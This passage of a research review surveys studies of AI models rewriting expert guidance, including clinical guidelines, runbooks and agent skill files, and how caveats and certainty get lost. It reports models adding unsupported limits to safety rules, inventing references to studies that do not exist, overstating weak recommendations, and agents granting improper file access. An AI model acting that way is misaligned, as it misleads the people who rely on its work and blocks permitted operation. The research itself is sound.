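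GPT-5.2 was as accurate on the content of the guideline's weak recommendations as on the strong ones, and got 14 of the 15 weak ones right. But it stated two thirds of the weak ones with the wrong degree of firmness, which left doctors and patients the wrong amount of room to decide otherwise. A doctor who checked only the content of its answers would have missed these errors.

The researchers then added a sentence to the request, telling the model to consider the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence and to adjust its wording to suit. The certainty now matched in 56 of the 59 answers (94.9 per cent) and the content in 57. Since the certainty was wrong in only three answers, at least 12 of the 15 weak recommendations must have been properly hedged, compared with five before.

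The new request did not include the labels, so the model could evidently identify weak recommendations when asked, but had been leaving this information out of its ordinary answers. Du and colleagues found the same gap in Gemini's handling of hospital notes. The original question may have encouraged the omission because it asked for "the most appropriate management approach", which sounds like a request for one firm answer. A doctor asked the same question by a colleague may well also give one firm answer.

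The study included only 15 weak recommendations, the category that matters most here, and a single answer to each case. The specialists had to know how strong each recommendation was to judge the wording, but this may have made them more alert to a misplaced "should" than a busy doctor would be. The study is also indirect evidence about editing, because a model rewriting a guideline has the words "we suggest" in its input and should find them easier to keep than a model that has to recall or look up the panel's position.

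### Advice where the panel gave none

Guideline panels sometimes review the evidence and decide not to make a recommendation. Śmietański, Zamkowski and Tyszka (2026), in *Lessons Learned From AI-Assisted Guideline Generation in Parastomal Hernia Repair*, tested whether a model would do the same. A parastomal hernia is a bulge beside a stoma, the opening that surgeons make in the abdomen to divert the bowel. The researchers, hernia surgeons and a physicist, gave GPT-5.1 the 52 clinical papers that corresponded to the references in the European Hernia Society's 2017 guidelines on the condition. They explained the GRADE method to the model and asked it for recommendations on the same nine questions.

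They report full or nearly full agreement on six of the nine, though by the labels in their own detailed comparison the count is nearer five. On the remaining questions the model did not contradict the panel. It took a position where the panel had stayed neutral:

- The panel made no formal recommendation on leaving a hernia alone if it causes few symptoms. The model weakly recommended watching and waiting.
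- The panel favoured neither keyhole nor open surgery. The model suggested considering keyhole surgery for suitable patients in experienced centres.
- The panel preferred no particular position for the mesh in open repair. The model suggested placing it behind the muscle, and strongly recommended against one technique that uses a collagen mesh.

The strong recommendation is the hardest to defend. It rested on one long-term series of patients in which many hernias came back, and Śmietański and colleagues concede that it is arguably too assertive. It also goes against GRADE's general rule that strong recommendations need better evidence. On diagnosis, the model and the panel agreed about what to do, but the model tended to rate the evidence "low" where the panel had often rated it "very low".

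The model's weak recommendations are less clearly mistakes. Under GRADE, a panel may make a weak recommendation on very poor evidence. Many surgeons already reason, as the model did, that waiting makes sense for mild hernias because repairs often fail and many hernias never cause trouble. Surgeons also have to decide what to do for each patient, and may get little help from a panel that declines to choose. Even so, a reader of the model's version would not learn that specialists had studied the same papers and found no adequate basis for a choice. Śmietański and colleagues attribute the difference to how much uncertainty the panel and the model would each tolerate before giving advice. They think a human panel has to set that threshold because it also depends on patients' values and on what hospitals can provide.

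The agreement on the other questions is less impressive than it looks, because the model may have taken some of its answers from the 2017 guidelines, which it had in the same session as a framework it was told not to copy. The comparison also comes from one conversation, judged by two of the authors, and the model was drafting from research papers, not editing the panel's text. Still, it suggests that a model asked to make a guideline "complete" could turn every "no recommendation" into a weak recommendation.

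### "Either drug" becomes "the new drug"

For *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, Knauer, Greß and colleagues (2026) chose a 2021 guideline on peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a group of rare blood cancers. The haematology and oncology societies of the German-speaking countries were revising their guideline and had kept the drafts secret. In August 2025 the researchers gave the 2021 version to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini, let them search the web, and asked them to propose an update. The societies published their own update in October.

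The official revision made 30 substantive changes. The OpenAI model anticipated 40 per cent of them and Gemini 36.7 per cent, counting partial matches as half. Both models found the landmark trials and new approvals, but they were much worse at judging how those trials should change the guidance.

The societies often kept an established treatment and listed a newer one as an alternative. The models predicted that the newer one would replace it, for example that a chemotherapy combination with the drug brentuximab vedotin would replace the old standard, CHOP. They also predicted that new molecular subtypes of the disease would determine which treatment patients got, but the societies used the subtypes only to classify patients. The drafts presented some drugs approved in America or Japan as the current standard of care, although the guideline is for German-speaking countries. This advice may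 have been right elsewhere, but the drafts left out where it applied.

The drafts also contained outright errors, 62 from the OpenAI model and 36 from Gemini. Twelve of the OpenAI model's errors were references to studies that do not exist. The same model scored 99.2 per cent when the researchers had it look up facts about one trial at a time, so it could find the facts but not report them reliably throughout a long document. In the first half of its draft, 11 of the 13 trial results it quoted were correct, compared with five of 13 in the second half. These are small numbers from one document, and the researchers offer several possible causes, but it would be unwise to check the opening pages of a long AI draft closely and skim the rest.

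Knauer and colleagues then gave the two models 28 guidelines that the societies' own experts had recently updated and asked them to look for mistakes. Gemini listed possible errors and the OpenAI model checked the list. The researchers checked what the models flagged and confirmed a median of 16.5 language errors per guideline. They also confirmed a number of content errors, including a faulty formula for the Sokal score, which doctors use to estimate risk in a type of leukaemia. The faulty formula could have led a doctor to put a high-risk patient in the low-risk group and choose the wrong first treatment. The run cost less than 50 cents a document, and checking the flags took a person 10 to 15 minutes.

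So the experts' own text already contained errors, and a careful edit by the same models might have corrected an incorrect formula in it. The researchers did not reread all 28 guidelines themselves, so they don't know how many errors the models missed. The models also had to be prompted to look for errors. While drafting the lymphoma update, they copied an invalid trial number from a published paper without flagging it.

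### A teacher's story becomes a principle

In all of these studies, the reviewers could compare one text with another. Some losses are visible only to the person who supplied the material. Dennis Kennedy, who teaches law at Michigan State University, has described one that occurred when he was preparing a class with a language model. The material he gave it included a story from his own career, in which the only person who understood a certain system had quit and Kennedy discovered the envelope that held the keys and the pager. He tells the story so that students feel what it means to depend on one person.

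The model returned a speaking brief with timings, sections, rankings and appendices, and called it "final" and "non-lossy". It made the envelope a central part of the class, though Kennedy had meant it as one illustration among several. It also turned a framework for testing assumptions into capitalised verdicts, such as "KILL" and "PIVOT". Kennedy had decided none of this and was still designing the class. He thought some of the verdicts were far more absolute than anything in the conversation justified.

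A pharmacist's method would probably have missed this, because the story was still there and may all have been true. Its weight had changed, and only Kennedy knew how much he had intended it to carry. Similarly, only the pump technician would know how much weight she had intended if her remark about the seal became the first heading of a manual's chapter on faults.

This is one person's account of one session. Kennedy has not shown his prompts alongside the result. He thinks asking about their exact wording misses the point, because he believes the problem builds up over long conversations in which the user keeps accepting the model's suggestions. He may be right, but without the prompts nobody else can repeat the session. He also objects partly because the model finished something he had wanted to leave open, and another teacher might have welcomed the structure.

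Kennedy (2026) has since developed a theory from such episodes in *Beyond Hallucination*. He uses the term "semantic laundering" for the way fluent rewriting removes odd phrases, contradictions and weak signals, and supports the theory with four moments from his own work with AI. In one, a model tried to merge a list of similar short instructions, and he stopped it because the variants differed in intensity. He says another "proved" his point, which one exchange cannot do, and he offers propositions for others to test. He also discloses that Claude and Gemini helped with the preliminary drafting. The paper is a good source of hypotheses, and the one about conversion into rigid procedures matches what happened to the pump note, but the paper includes no count of how often any of this happens.

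### Comparisons outside medicine

Few such comparisons exist outside medicine, and most of those come from software. The nearest equivalent is more favourable to AI than the medical studies. Mircea, Gevrek and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions*, asked 26 students and professionals to write five wishes each for a new programming tool. GPT-4o rewrote the wishes, and the participants compared the rewrites with their originals. They generally rated the rewrites better on readability, reasoning, clarity and, more surprisingly, how well they matched what the writer had meant.

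In 43 per cent of the 130 cases, writers said the model had added something important they had not stated. Twenty of the 26 writers reported no loss of detail in any of their five statements, and the writers found factual or logical errors in only seven rewrites. This is direct evidence that a rewrite can recover unstated knowledge as well as remove it, since the writers were best placed to know what they had meant.

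Several features of the study made that result more likely. Every statement had to follow the pattern "As a [user], I want [goal] so that [benefit]", which includes a place for the reason. The prompt called for completeness, whereas Jones and colleagues' prompts encouraged brevity. A wish for a tool also contains few exceptions that editing could remove. Writers who see a sensible extra detail may also agree that they had it in mind when they did not. The ten more experienced users found six of the seven errors, and the 16 less experienced users found one. The less experienced users may therefore have approved some statements because they could not see the errors in them.

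Microsoft's engineers were less satisfied. *FixItFlow* (Unnikrishnan, Goel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns the comments engineers leave while fixing cloud failures into troubleshooting guides. Its designers worried most about invented content, so the system may include a command only if an engineer typed it exactly. Of 26 engineers who assessed the guides, 61.5 per cent rated them positively for clarity, 42.3 per cent for accuracy and 23.1 per cent for completeness. Apparently, three of 13 said they would adopt a guide after minor edits. The researchers also report that engineers resolved failures 2.3 times faster when a guide existed, but that figure seems to cover any linked guide, including those written by people.

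One would expect clear but incomplete guides from a system that kept the commands and lost what surrounded them. Some of the loss may come from how the system prepares its material. It discards comments of fewer than 25 characters that it considers useless, so it could drop a caveat such as "though I have been wrong", which is 24 characters long, if an engineer posted it as a separate comment. When there is too much text to process, the system takes the shorter comments first, so an engineer's long explanation of why a fix worked is the most likely to be left out. Human-written guides also leave things out. In an internal Microsoft study, missing information was the most common complaint about existing guides, at 32 per cent.

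*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) covers 232 incidents over 17 weeks at Amazon, where an AI assistant gave a software team first advice on each incident. In the second phase, the assistant also proposed additions to the team's manual once an incident was over, based on the difference between its first advice and what had solved the problem. The manual grew throughout, but this is weak evidence that the proposals worked, because it had already grown from about 61,000 to 76,000 words in the first eight weeks, before the assistant began proposing additions. A rough score for how specific the manual's vocabulary was fell slightly in both phases, though D'Antonio and Xie warn against drawing strong conclusions from it. No expert checked whether the new pages were right. But the method records what engineers did in cases the manual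 did not cover, and it adds exceptions, which polishing tends to remove.

Two other software projects had good results by restricting the task. In *Automating API Documentation from Crowdsourced Knowledge*, Kou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o build reference pages from programmers' answers on the website Stack Overflow. About a third of the points on those pages were missing from the official documentation, and most of the 12 people who tried the pages preferred them to the alternatives. The system sorts what it finds into seven categories, one of which is the conditions under which a piece of software works. The researchers scored the pages for correctness and repetition but did not count how many of the conditions in the original answers were kept.

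In *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence*, Eghbali, Liu and Pradel (2026) report that developers found AI-written descriptions of code more useful than the human originals. Their system aims to describe everything the code does, and its descriptions can be checked against the code, whereas a pumping station has no equivalent text to check guidance against.

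Reviewers can also prefer an AI draft that nobody has tested against practice. In *Evaluating the Performance of LLMs in Drafting NIH Data Management Plans* (2026), 21 people rated plans for handling research data and preferred those from a GPT model to examples from the US National Institutes of Health. Only three of them recognised the GPT plans as AI-written. But the model drafted new plans instead of editing expert text, so the study doesn't measure what is lost in editing.

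There is even less evidence on procedures where a mistake can injure someone. *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop* (2026) describes models revising the formal rules that limit when a system may operate. The models tended to tighten the limits and sometimes added new ones, without support in the description of the conditions the system was built for. This resembles the unsupported caution that Liao and colleagues found in scientific writing, and it is a problem because people are more likely to ignore a rule that forbids safe operation.

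Factories have begun to generate assembly instructions with language models, but the tests rarely involve assemblers. According to the review of earlier work in *Automated Assembly Instruction Generation from CAD Models Using Grounded Large Language Models* (2026), one team scored its instructions by their overlap with reference texts, and another checked the order, operation and position of parts in 50 simulated variants. *Does My README File Need To Be Updated?* (2026) notes that such overlap scores agree poorly with human judgment of software documentation. Neither assembly test could show whether an experienced fitter would have found a warning missing.

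## Effects on the people and AI agents who follow the guidance

Most of the evidence so far compares one text with another. Whether a rewrite does harm or good depends on whether people act differently when a "usually" is missing, or make fewer mistakes when the page is clearer. Researchers have studied readers mainly by asking what they believe after reading an AI's answer. They can measure the effects on AI agents more exactly, because a program can check whether an agent finished a task correctly with each version of its instructions.

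### Hedged, neutral and assertive answers

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested how an AI's tone affects people's opinions. They showed 304 American adults 24 claims each, half factual and half matters of opinion. Participants rated each claim on a slider from 0 (certainly false, or complete disagreement) to 100, read an AI's answer, and then set the slider again. The answers were meant to have the same content, but some contained hedges such as "I'm not sure", some were neutral, and some contained phrases such as "Undoubtedly".

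The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the AI's position:

> shift = a × (rating after − rating before)

Here a is 1 if the AI supported the claim and −1 if it rejected it. If someone rates a claim at 30, reads that it is true and moves to 55, the shift is 25 points, and that person has changed sides by crossing the midpoint.

Hedged answers moved people by 10.6 points on average, assertive answers by 13.2 and neutral answers by 15.6. Neutral and assertive answers both had significantly more effect than hedged ones, but only neutral answers made people significantly more likely to change sides. An editor can therefore make advice more persuasive just by deleting the doubt, as in the pump manual's "Wait 10 minutes", without adding "always".

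Tone made the most difference to people who were unsure at the start. This is a concern for anyone writing for newcomers, who have few opinions about pumps. But the hedges in this experiment, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer", were much heavier than "usually" or "about". The AI was also always right in the factual half, so participants who held back because of a hedge were doubting a correct answer.

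A hedge is more useful when it shows which advice is likely to be wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a model's answers and explanations for exam and trivia questions and estimate the chance that each answer was correct. Participants did not see the probability the model gave to its answer, from which the researchers could calculate the model's confidence.

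People who read the model's ordinary explanations overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. In a second experiment, 179 of the participants saw explanations written to express low, medium or high confidence. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were more accurate and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

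The overestimation may be partly a result of how the researchers chose the questions. They wanted a wide range of model confidence, and the models got only 50 to 63 per cent of the chosen questions right. People who expected a more reliable assistant would have been too trusting whatever the wording. The choice of questions is less likely to explain the benefit of matching the wording to the confidence, because the researchers found that benefit by comparing different explanations.

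An experienced technician's hedges may work in the same way if she hedges most where she is most often wrong. Wu and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which phrases such as "I'm not sure" made people more likely to check an answer themselves and less likely to rely on a wrong one. Someone who reads "I suspect the seal" has the same reason to check. But neither Wu's nor Steyvers's participants had to carry out a procedure, and a statement in an employer's manual carries a different authority from a chatbot's answer to a trivia question.

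### Guidelines revised by watching nurses use them

Unpolished expert text also causes mistakes. Jones and colleagues, whose pharmacists found omissions in GPT-4's drug guides, cite an earlier study of injectable-medicine guidelines that people had revised through user testing. The revised guidelines increased the number of intravenous doses that staff gave without any error by a factor of 2.5. Its researchers estimated a 96 per cent probability that the revision was cost-effective.

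The original guidelines are therefore a poor standard for comparison. They may have contained every fact a pharmacist would want, but nurses using them still made errors that a clearer version prevented. Jones and colleagues add that most medication errors related to guidelines involve documents that local health care organisations produce themselves. One country can have many thousands of these documents, and the organisations often lack staff trained in writing and information design. If nobody would otherwise revise a confusing document, an AI edit with a few omissions could still prevent more errors than it causes.

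The 2.5-fold gain does not show that polishing would help, because user testing is a very different process. An editor who watches a nurse get stuck learns what the page is missing as well as what it says badly, while a model asked to make the page clearer has only the page. Jones and colleagues attribute the gains to both the testing and good writing practice, so a model that follows the writing advice might achieve some of them, but they did not test this by having nurses prepare drugs from GPT-4's versions. Cho's novice tutors did write better replies with an AI-written guide, but only a model graded the replies.

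### What staff in construction firms report

For their master's thesis at the University of Gothenburg, *Behind the curtain of knowledge creation*, Amedi and Hani (2025) interviewed 25 people at 15 Swedish construction companies. Most had engineering backgrounds and years of experience, and all used AI at work. Only four of the companies had formally built AI into their systems, so many people used private accounts.

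One interviewee gave an AI a 150-page report and received a single page that he called "completely magical". He said he often couldn't understand such reports even when he read only their conclusions. Without the summary, he would not have read all 150 pages carefully, so he may have learned more from one page with missing caveats than he would have otherwise.

Others were uneasy about what they no longer did themselves. One feared that information would go from a mass of data through an AI and straight into a report, and that "it never goes through my head". Another saved time by using AI to structure a conference talk, but felt she did not understand the material well enough. A reader like this may be less able to notice when something is missing, because that depends on having thought about the subject.

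Interviewees said they trusted AI more in fields they already knew. One asked it why property companies structure development deals in a certain way, and judged the answer about 90 per cent correct, which was enough to fill the gaps in his memory. A new employee would have needed the answer more but could not have told which part was wrong, so relying on it would have been riskier. This fits Collins's view that a text works best for readers who already share the practice behind it.

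A few interviewees now ask an AI questions they would once have asked a colleague or an outside contact, in one case to avoid "bothering" people. This could matter as much as the wording of a guideline, because a newcomer who asks an AI instead of phoning the pump technician may not learn about the opened line, which the manual omits. Other interviewees said they could not manage without discussing their work, and some blamed the loss of contact on remote working rather than AI.

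In the interviews, one developer also described a problem with written knowledge that has nothing to do with AI. He said an earlier effort to collect practical lessons took years and became "extremely static" while the work kept changing. Projects differed so much that he could not predict which question he would face next. Editing those lessons faithfully would not have solved this problem.

Amedi and Hani recruited people who already used AI, partly through their own professional networks, so sceptics are probably underrepresented. They also relied on participants' accounts of their work and did not compare any of the AI summaries with the originals. The interviews can suggest how a lost caveat might go unnoticed, but not how often that happens.

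### Skills written by experts and by the agents themselves

With AI agents, researchers can change the instructions and keep everything else the same. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of a language model and a harness, the software through which the model uses files and tools, on 87 professional tasks. Each task came with skill files for that kind of work. Each combination attempted every task three times with the skill files and three times without, and automatic tests determined whether each attempt succeeded.

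The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent. The gain ranged from 4.1 percentage points for the weakest model to 25.7 for another. In one task, agents had to use American river data to identify places at risk of flooding. Without the skill, they tried simple thresholds or the wrong statistical distribution and passed 1.9 per cent of the time. The skill named the standard distribution for flood frequency, the Log-Pearson Type III, and gave the exact functions for calculating it. Agents who had the skill passed 68.5 per cent of the time.

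The average gain would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Li and colleagues rejected tasks in which skills made no measurable difference and chose skills from the top quarter for quality. The benchmark's skills averaged 10.1 on their 12-point scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) describes tests on the same benchmark in which agents had to decide for themselves which skills to load and then find the useful ones among irrelevant ones. The agents' performance fell substantially, even though the expert-selected skills were still available.

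Li and colleagues also tested whether agents could write their own skills. In one session, the agent read the task and wrote skill files without solving it. It then tried to solve the task in a new session, using those files. The table shows the percentage of attempts that passed.

| Agent | No skills | Skills it wrote itself | Skills selected by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
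| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Agents did 8 to 12 points worse with skills they had written themselves than with none. The loss was much smaller on an earlier version of the benchmark, for which *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent skills, quotes a loss of 1.3 points from self-written skills and a gain of 16.2 from expert-selected ones. Researchers cannot compare the scores directly because the tasks changed between versions. According to *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), only 79 of the current 87 tasks were in an earlier set of 86, and some of those 79 had new instructions or skills.

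The experiment did not test rewriting, so the table does not prove that AI-written guidance does harm. The agents had no expert's text to work from, like a model asked to write a pump manual without the technician's note.

Li and colleagues examined 12 runs with extreme results, and in 10 of them the agent never opened or mentioned the skills it had written. An agent that ignores a file should do about as well as one that has no file, so poor advice cannot explain all of the loss. Writing the skills could also use up effort meant for the task. In one run, the agent produced and checked a correct answer while writing its skill, but saved it in a temporary folder, as the instructions not to solve the task seemed to require. The run ended before the agent produced an answer that counted.

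### When a shorter or firmer skill makes the work harder

Agents also did worse with expert-selected skills on 13 of the 87 tasks. Li and colleagues compared runs with and without the skills and found a common cause. The skill prescribed one correct method without stating where it applied or offering a simpler alternative. In an exam-scheduling task, for example, agents seem to have followed a general recipe instead of a better approach they would have chosen without it. The researchers recommend that skills state the limits of their advice.

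This is the most direct evidence in these studies that a missing scope condition can worsen the result, but the losses were small. The largest was 7.4 percentage points, or four attempts out of 54. A difference that small could arise by chance, particularly when researchers pick out the worst of 87 tasks. The comparison of runs makes the explanation more plausible, but no one added the missing limits to those skills and ran them again.

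Li and colleagues also found that longer skill files helped less. Tasks with compact files gained 19.0 points, those with standard-length files 21.5, those with detailed files 14.5, and the five with the longest files only 0.7. This supports cutting expert text, but the long and short files covered different tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

Xing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Skill Remember?*, ran a better test by shortening the same files. A Gemini model rewrote SkillsBench's skills, and agents attempted the same tasks with the original or a rewritten version. The researchers were interested in "operational anchors", small concrete details that an agent would struggle to work out for itself, such as a command option, a threshold, a formula or a rule about a file format.

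One task required the agent to write code that builds a pivot table, a kind of summary table, in a spreadsheet. The skill specified that a setting called cacheId had to be 0. This detail is only a few characters in a long file, so a summary could easily omit it and still describe the method correctly. The agent might then write code that looked right, get a broken spreadsheet and spend a long time finding out why. In the technician's note, "longer if the line has been opened" is a similar detail.

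One rewriting strategy kept code and commands, another kept rules and formulas, and a third kept the order of steps along with checks, constraints and common pitfalls. In a fourth condition, the researchers used a simple statistical model to select one of the three for each task, based on features such as how much code the skill contained. The table shows the results on 20 tasks that the researchers had not used to develop their method, with the original skills set at 1. Tokens are the small pieces of text that companies count to measure a model's use.

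| Version of the skill | Test score | Length of skill | Tokens used while working | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Code and commands kept | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Rules and formulas kept | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Steps and checks kept | 0.90 | 0.58 | 1.14 | 1.11 |
| Strategy chosen for each task | 1.01 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

The version that kept the steps and checks was 42 per cent shorter than the original, but the agent using it used 14 per cent more tokens while working and scored lower. An organisation that measured only file length would have mistaken this for a saving. Choosing the strategy for each task cut total tokens by 7 per cent without lowering the score.

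The 14 per cent increase in token use was the worst case. With three other agents, the same rewrites raised token use by 3 to 7 per cent and lowered scores by only 2 or 3 per cent. Some of the extra use may be deliberate, because an agent with a list of checks has more to do. But on the 20 tasks, the extra work did not make up for whatever the rewrite had removed.

This result complicates the case for preserving caveats. The strategy that kept constraints and pitfalls did worse than the one that kept exact code and commands. The tasks were mostly technical, and a warning that a spreadsheet may break is less useful than the setting that prevents it. Keeping every expression of doubt in a manual would not make up for losing a specific detail such as the ten minutes.

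Two of the study's cases show how much the effect of a rewrite depends on what it cuts. For a task about formatting slides, the rewritten skill was 11 per cent of the original length, and the agent still passed all 12 tests while using 22 per cent fewer tokens. The original was a general manual for presentations, and most of it was irrelevant to the task. For an industrial control task, the rewrite removed only about 6 per cent of the text, keeping the method but cutting some of the mathematical explanation behind it. The agent went from passing all six tests to passing four, and used 11 per cent more tokens.

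Xing and colleagues think the agent needed the missing explanation. If they are right, losing the rationale damaged the work even though the steps were still there. But this is only one task, and an agent's performance can vary between attempts with identical instructions.

Another comparison measured the effect of losing details more generally. The researchers' software checked each rewrite against the original and restored missing protected details. When the researchers switched this step off, the average score fell from 101 to 95 per cent of the original's. The software checked mainly for technical terms, code and rules, so the result does not show how losing a word like "usually" would affect the score.

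### From a lost caveat to a harmful decision

One SkillsBench task comes close to showing how a missing warning leads to a bad result. The agent had to calculate an object's mass from a 3D scan in the STL format, which records coordinates without their units. The expert-selected skill included the warning "Do not assume millimeters". The skill an agent had written for itself stated that the coordinates were in millimetres, called this a "critical gotcha", and included a script to convert them. In both attempts, the agent ran the script without questioning it and, although every other step was correct, submitted a mass wrong by a factor of about a thousand.

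Here a firm statement in the guidance led directly to an answer that was marked wrong. The experiments on readers' beliefs can't show an effect like this. But the model had never been given the expert's warning, so it had not removed it. Ten days after these runs, the benchmark's maintainers changed the test to accept answers based on millimetres. The scan could apparently support either reading, so it is less clear that the original answer was wrong. A skill that stated the uncertainty might have prompted the agent to look for evidence about the units.

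Few studies follow a single caveat from an expert's text, through an AI edit, to a decision that hurts somebody, so the rest of the chain has to be pieced together from separate studies. In Du's hospital summaries, models turned possible diagnoses into definite ones, but nobody in that study treated a patient from a summary. Wu's participants gave more weight to unhedged answers, but the hedges were not written by an expert or removed by polishing. Xing's agents did worse with some shortened skills, but each rewrite changed many details at once.

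The missing step could make the problem smaller or larger than the separate findings suggest. A newcomer who replaces a sound seal may discover the mistake within the hour, in which case the manual's error wastes one seal. A nurse who misses a softened warning may have a colleague who remembers it. But if the newcomer trusts an early reading because nobody wrote that an opened line needs longer before a reading is reliable, the pump may fail days later, and nobody would think to compare the manual with the expert's note.

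## Tested ways to keep caveats and conditions through an AI edit

The easiest safeguard is to tell the editing model to keep each claim as certain as it was in the original, but this only partly works. In Belem's tests, about two in five rewrites still changed how certain a claim sounded, though a similar instruction did better in Maida's study. An organisation therefore also needs a way to detect these changes, or to keep the caveats out of the text the model edits.

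### Checking a rewrite against a list

A second model can check whether a rewrite has changed the meaning of its source. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, tested how reliable such checks are, using 80 short English passages with one qualifier changed in each. Forty of the changes affected how possible or necessary something was, 29 affected frequency or quantity ("some streams" became "all streams"), and 11 affected precision ("roughly 1.5 percent" became "exactly 1.5 percent").

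Four fairly small models judged each altered passage under three conditions. In the first, the altered qualifier was the only difference from the source. In the second, Google's Gemma 4 had also reworded the rest of the passage but copied the altered sentence exactly. The third used the same rewrites and gave the judge a checklist. The altered sentence was the same in all three, so a good judge would have rejected every version. The table shows the percentage that each judge wrongly approved.

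| Judge | Only the qualifier changed | Rest of the passage reworded too | Same rewrite, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45 | 79 | 24 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16 | 78 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 | 35 | 0 |

Judges wrongly approved more passages when the rest of the text was reworded around the one changed word. Among passages that a judge had ruled on in both versions, the increase ranged from 23 percentage points for GLM to 60 for DeepSeek. No judge approved a passage with one changed word and then rejected the fuller rewrite. A polished manual page resembles the fuller rewrite, so a judge that catches every one-word change in a trial may still miss many when checking real edits.

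The judges sometimes noticed the change but approved the rewrite anyway. One source said that we "often" mistake familiarity for understanding, and the altered version said "always". DeepSeek rejected the version in which only that word had changed, but it approved the full rewrite and called the change minor. When given the checklist, it rejected the same rewrite and cited the change in frequency. This suggests that the checklist helped partly by telling the judge which differences matter.

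The checklist told the judge to check:

- every factual claim
- qualifications
- negation
- possibility as against necessity
- how often something happens
- scope
- claims about causes

It added that a version was unacceptable if it changed the level of certainty or added or left out any claim, even if the gist was the same. Poetic wording alone did not count as a difference, and the judge had to identify the exact change. These few sentences reduced wrongful approvals by 24 points for GLM, 34 for Qwen, 55 for Gemma and 76 for DeepSeek.

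### What the checklist result leaves open

Kaliutau did not test whether the checklist also makes judges reject good paraphrases. The only acceptable versions in the test were the source passages with a heading added, so a judge that rejected every reworded passage would have had a perfect score. With the checklist, GLM rejected eight of 77 headed copies, compared with three or four without it. An organisation that used a judge that rejects good paraphrases might have to pay people to review many false alarms.

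A reviewer who read 24 of the rewrites without seeing the verdicts found a possible change of meaning besides the planted one in 20 of them. A judge with the checklist could therefore have rejected a rewrite for one of those other changes and missed the planted one. The checklist made judges much stricter, but the test did not measure how well they would find a single lost "usually" in an otherwise faithful page.

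One annotator chose the passages, one model wrote all the rewrites, and Kaliutau is the paper's only author. The judges gave no usable answer in 36 of 960 cases, and only three of the eight planned comparisons met the completeness standards set in advance. The missing answers could not have changed the direction of any result. The passages were general prose, not procedures, and the study did not include the newest and largest models.

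Model judges may be lenient in other tasks too. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, a review, covers two studies in which models and people scored clinical guidelines with AGREE II, a standard instrument for rating guideline quality. It reports that the models gave higher average scores than people did in both studies, by 12.5 per cent in one and by 22 to 60 percentage points in the other. It is therefore better to use a model's approval to decide what a person should read first than to replace human review.

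### Storing certainty and scope in separate fields

Another approach is to take the caveats out of the prose that the model edits. *From Writing Advice to Manuscript Governance* (2026), a framework for revising academic papers, treats words such as "may" and "suggests" as part of the claim, and so as a boundary that an edit must leave alone. The style around them can change. In a guideline, the boundary could be a set of labelled fields for the strength of the recommendation, the quality of the evidence, the scope and the rationale. The pump technician's note might become:

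- Advice: usually wait about 10 minutes before relying on the pressure reading
- Applies to: the older pumps
- Exception: wait longer if the line has been opened
- Reason: not given
- Source: the technician's name and extension

*Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) tested labelled fields in the notes that AI agents compress and store. Kwon wrote two versions of each of 60 claims, with the same content. One version gave the source and the certainty on separate lines, and the other gave them in brackets after the claim. A model then compressed each note together with several unrelated ones to a total of 25 or 12 words. Another run of the model, given only the compressed text, checked whether it stated the claim as fact, qualified it or left it out.

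With Claude Haiku 4.5, the doubt survived in 30 per cent of the labelled notes and 14 per cent of the bracketed ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56 and 41 per cent. Kwon then wrote 60 new claims and published a prediction before testing them on Haiku. The gap between labelled and bracketed notes was again about 15 points.

Notes that gave the source and certainty in full sentences, such as "It is unconfirmed", also had this benefit, and Kwon found no detectable difference between them and the labelled notes. Making a bracketed note longer with irrelevant text did not help. An expert's doubt is therefore probably more likely to survive in its own sentence or line than in brackets. Fields have the advantage that ordinary software can check them. Kwon's program rejects a record if the source contains a hedge but the certainty field reads "asserted", or if the source names a speaker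 but the source field is empty.

The results come from extreme compression, and Kwon does not claim a benefit when the model has more room. Kwon tested two models from one company, and models from the same company did most of the judging. Haiku removed the expressions of doubt from even the labelled notes in over two thirds of its attempts, because it could rewrite the labels too. A stricter system would send the model only the advice and have software reattach the other fields. Kwon did not test this, but software that restored missing technical details raised the scores of Xing's agents.

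Fields also handle disagreement poorly. In one of Kwon's examples, the sales team said that the Helsinki office owned a client relationship, while the account plan listed Berlin. Both sources had to go into the record's single source field. Three of the six claims on which labels did worst were of this kind. Two technicians who disagreed about the ten minutes would need two entries, each with a name. MYCIN's single certainty factor hid the same kind of disagreement among doctors.

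### Readers can ignore a separate warning

A field that survives editing helps only if the reader takes it into account. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested this with AI agents that decided who could open restricted files. An agent's stored notes overstated a user's clearance. Without a warning, all five models granted improper access in 77 per cent of cases. A label saying that the note had not been reconciled reduced this to 18 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 33 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. It had little effect on Llama (71 per cent) and none on GPT-4o mini or Qwen.

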